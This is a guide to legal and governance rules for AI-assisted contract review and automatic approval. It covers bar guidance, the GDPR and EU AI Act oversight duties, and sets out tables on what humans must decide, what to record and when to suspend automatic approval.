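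It is unclear what counts as delegating, as Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) pointed out before the bill passed. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI can help evaluate documents as long as attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment. That view would allow a system to recommend a label, but it doesn't settle whether a system may approve a contract by itself. The law covers only AI that can generate content such as text, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary comparison program that confirms a contract is unchanged.

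California's bar also considered a stricter standard, a change to its competence rule that would have required lawyers to verify every AI output (California Courts Newsroom, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). The drafting committee revised the proposal after public comments. The revised version, State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for professional judgment about what goes into and comes out of an AI tool, and requires verification specifically for legal authorities that a lawyer cites.

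Bar associations are more cautious about AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. A proposed Florida opinion would prohibit agents from negotiating claims or doing anything that requires an attorney's own judgment, according to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. A committee is due to vote on it in the week of December 7, 2026, and final approval would probably come in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats supervising automated systems separately from systems authorised to act. These guidelines don't change New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes.

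Under the Oregon State Bar's opinion on AI agents for client intake, a lawyer should supervise the company that provides the agent rather than the agent itself, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Applied to contract review, this would mean asking the software vendor how it tests for misses and when it changes the model, as well as checking the output.

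### What the company has to be able to show

Lawyers' rules don't bind the procurement staff and contract managers who approve many agreements. The company's own duties apply whoever does the approving.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller is responsible for following the law's data protection principles and must be able to show that it does. The article doesn't require a person to read every vendor notice. But the EDPB holds that the controller makes the final decision on subprocessors, so the German retailer couldn't excuse a bad decision by showing that its software had labelled the notice "routine". In the Coinbase Europe case, the monitoring software was misconfigured, and the regulator fined the company.

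Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly serious effects on an individual. It normally wouldn't cover labeling a supplier's contract, which concerns a relationship between two companies. It could apply if the system automatically rejected a freelancer's contract, because a freelancer is an individual.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

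*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. The Annex III entry closest to contract review covers AI that helps courts or arbitrators research and apply the law. Reviewing a company's own commercial contracts isn't listed, so Article 14 generally doesn't apply to it.

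The same software could still become high-risk if the company used it for something on the list, such as deciding which employees to promote or dismiss. The oversight duty will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A guideline on human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is also about high-risk systems.

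A company can use Article 14 as a checklist anyway, but it would be an incomplete one, because even a reviewer who understands automation bias can't override a label on a document they never see.

### Having a person read everything

The law therefore allows several approaches, and the most cautious is to have a person check every item. Senior lawyers at Shoosmiths still sign off the output of the firm's tool, and Anthropic describes the output of its legal tools as drafts for attorney review. But reading every output is much less protective than reading every document, because a lawyer can confirm a label from a two-line summary without reading the contract.

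The best argument for having a person read the documents is that they can notice a problem that no question covers, such as the Indian support staff's access to the payroll data.

Having lawyers read every contract is expensive. At the 3.1 hours per contract that LegalOn's survey found, 10,000 contracts would take 31,000 hours, or about 17 lawyers working 1,800 hours a year. Vendor notices take much less time, and under the routing rule, reading everything can still be worthwhile if a miss is expensive enough.

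Scott Stevenson of Spellbook raised a different objection when he told Anthropic that AI is good at spotting issues and people are not. He sells contract software, so he has an interest in the claim, but Onit's study also found that lawyers miss issues. For the most important contracts, the company can have reviewers decide before they see the system's label.

### Having a person read what the system selects

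Spellbook sells a system that reviews each contract before a lawyer opens it. The system marks clean, routine agreements "ready to approve" and flags the rest, and the user decides what happens next (Stevenson, 2026). In Artificial Lawyer's *Spellbook Launches ‘CLM Killer’ ACM* (2026), Spellbook argues that triage, first-pass review and chasing signatures don't need a lawyer, so lawyers can spend their time on the contracts that call for judgment.

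When the model selects which documents people review, a document it wrongly classifies as harmless may never reach a person. A company can reduce this problem by selecting some documents using facts that don't depend on the model's reading. For example, it could have a person review every notice from a vendor that handles payroll data, using its own records to identify those vendors by name. Reviewers will then have to read many harmless notices.

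If a manager clicks a "ready to approve" button without opening the contract, the company's records will show a human decision that nobody really made. The company should either require the manager to read the contract or record the approval as automatic. If it records automatic approvals accurately, it knows which items to include in its sample checks.

### Letting the system approve and checking samples

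Some products approve agreements without a person signing off on each one. For example, Dynamic Business recommends LawGeex for approving routine agreements in high volumes. People then check samples of what the system approved.

This approach at least makes it clear who made the decision, and a proper sample measures the error rate, which a click does not. A human check may also add little accuracy on narrow questions, as in the Los Angeles trial.

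But checking a sample can't guarantee that any particular miss is caught, and a check next month is too late if the deadline to object passes this week. Companies can address both problems by automatically approving only items where even a bad error would do little harm, and by checking samples while the approvals can still be undone.

The ban on delegating legal work is a stronger objection to having a model interpret new wording than to having a program only check whether a contract contains the exact text a lawyer approved in advance. In the second case, the lawyer has already made the legal judgment.

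Companies should be especially careful with approval systems built by an AI model. One task in AppSci-Bench is to build a system that finds policy violations in documents meant for customers. Srivastava and colleagues report that the best setup, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 54 out of 100. The task isn't contract review, and the scoring is strict, because it counts the worst of three separately built systems for each test document. But across the benchmark, Opus 5 also obtained just 65% of the requirements that a simulated business user revealed only when asked. A system built this way might therefore leave out some of the company's rules.

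### A division of work

A company can use different approaches for different documents. The division below combines the legal duties with the evidence on errors, and no regulator prescribes it. The following items always go to a person, though not always to a lawyer.

| Item | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New country where people store or view data | Privacy officer | The rules depend on facts that the contract may not contain |
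| New purpose or new kind of data | Privacy officer | The vendor may become a controller or gain access to sensitive data |
| Change of governing law | Lawyer | Clauses can change their effect while their wording stays the same |
| Change to liability | Lawyer | One miss can cost more than years of reviews |
| Change to notice periods or objection rights | Lawyer | Later changes may become harder to stop |
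| Missing or unreadable page or annex | Contract manager, who requests a copy | The system has no text to judge |
| Case that the playbook doesn't cover | Owner of the playbook | Nobody has decided what the company accepts |

These rules should also cover changes that seem to favour the company, since a model can misidentify who benefits. The company wants a person to judge changes to liability clauses, including whether they help or hurt the company.

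The system can approve two kinds of items by itself, provided none of the rules above applies.

| Item | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to approved text | The file is complete, and the names, dates and amounts pass fixed checks | A lawyer has already approved the wording |
| Reversible, low-value item | The company can undo it without the vendor's consent, and it involves no personal data | An error is cheap to correct |

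An example of an exact match is an NDA on the company's own template that the other side has signed without edits. An ordinary program can confirm that only the names and the date differ. Each approved template should have an expiry date so that a lawyer reviews it again in case the law has changed.

A cancellable €40-a-month subscription to a stock photo service would qualify as reversible and low-value. The company should also set a yearly limit per vendor, because a hundred small approvals can add up to a large commitment. A change to a vendor's bank details should never qualify, even though it looks routine. Fraudsters request such changes to divert payments, and the company may not get the money back. Someone should confirm the change by calling the vendor on a number the company already has.

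Many documents will fall between the two tables. For example, the model may mark a supplier's own contract as compliant with every playbook rule, but no lawyer has approved the wording because it is new. A person should read the contract in full unless the routing rule shows that a miss would cost too little to justify the review. If the company can't estimate that cost, a person should read it.

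Before switching on automatic approval, the company can apply these rules to last year's documents, without acting on the results, to see how much reading the rules would save. A lawyer should read a sample of the documents the system would have approved, with extra checks on the types where a miss would be expensive. If the rules would have approved very few documents, automatic approval may not be worth maintaining.

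### What the reviewer receives

A reviewer needs the evidence as well as the label. For the payroll vendor's email, the system could present the two changes like this:

| | New support company | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the email | Staff in India will view payroll data in Ireland | Notice of future subcontractors falls to 10 days |
| Terms in force | Clause 14 requires written consent for access from outside the EU | Clause 7.2, as amended, requires 30 days |
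| Why a person has to decide | New place of access | Change to objection rights |
| What the system could not establish | The company's legal name, the fields its staff can open and the transfer safeguards | Whether the vendor can change the period by email |

The first two rows should quote the exact wording and link to the page it came from. The reviewer also needs the full email, its attachments and the deadline for objecting. The row of unanswered questions keeps the form from looking more complete than it is.

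When the system sends a change to a reviewer, it only needs to state briefly which rule required the review. It shouldn't add a long explanation of why the change is probably harmless.

### Who can overrule the system

Anyone who handles a document should be able to send it to a person with one click and without giving a reason. Downgrading an item from "material" to "routine" should be harder, because this is how material items get missed. Only the person named in the first table should be able to do it, with a short written reason. The department that wants to buy the product should not have this power, since it has an interest in a quick approval.

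Once a person has marked an item as material, the system shouldn't be able to change the label back, even if a newer model classifies the item differently. It can show the difference to the reviewer.

Items that need two decisions also need someone to settle disagreements. In the payroll case, the privacy officer might accept the support company while the lawyer rejects the shorter notice period, and they can give the vendor separate answers. If they disagree about the same change, the head of the legal department should decide. The company should also set a default for when nobody decides in time. For example, it could send an objection two working days before the deadline and still be able to withdraw it later.

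### What to record

The GDPR's accountability rule is a good reason to keep records, and they also make it possible to repair mistakes. For each item, the company should store:

- the file as it arrived and the text that the system captured from it;
- the versions of the model, instructions and playbook;
- the label, the supporting passages and the rule that routed the item;
- who made the final decision, when, and any reason they gave, or the fact that the system approved the item automatically.

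If a company records which version of its software approved each document, it can list every document approved by a version that turns out to be faulty. It can then start by reviewing the contracts it can still cancel or renegotiate. Without these records, it would have to search its whole archive.

The company should keep the records for as long as the contract can give rise to a claim. They may contain personal data, so the company should restrict access and avoid copying whole payroll files into the log when a reference to the stored original is enough.

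### When to return to full review

Automatic approval should stop when there is reason to doubt that it still works. The company should decide in advance which events will trigger a stop, because people under pressure to close deals will find reasons to continue.

| Event | What people should review |
|---|---|
| A sample check finds a material item that the system approved | New items of that kind, and past ones that the company can still reverse |
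| A planted error passes | New documents of the same type until someone finds the cause |
| The vendor changes the model, or the company changes its instructions | All new items until the new version passes an item-by-item test |
| The system processed fewer items than arrived | The missing items, immediately |
| Documents arrive in a new language or format | All documents of that kind until the company has tested them |
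| The law changes | Approved templates and past approvals that depend on the old rule |

A single miss among 300 checked items can justify stopping automatic approval, because the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.6%. The company can resume automatic approval after it has found the cause, corrected it and checked a fresh sample.

A company can suspend automated approval only if it has enough people to do the extra reading. If the system approves 100 items a week and the company suspends it for two weeks, reviewers will have 200 more items to read. A company that has cut its review team to match the automated workload won't be able to read them all. Companies should keep trained staff available or arrange help from an outside law firm, and reviewers should start with the items with the nearest deadlines.
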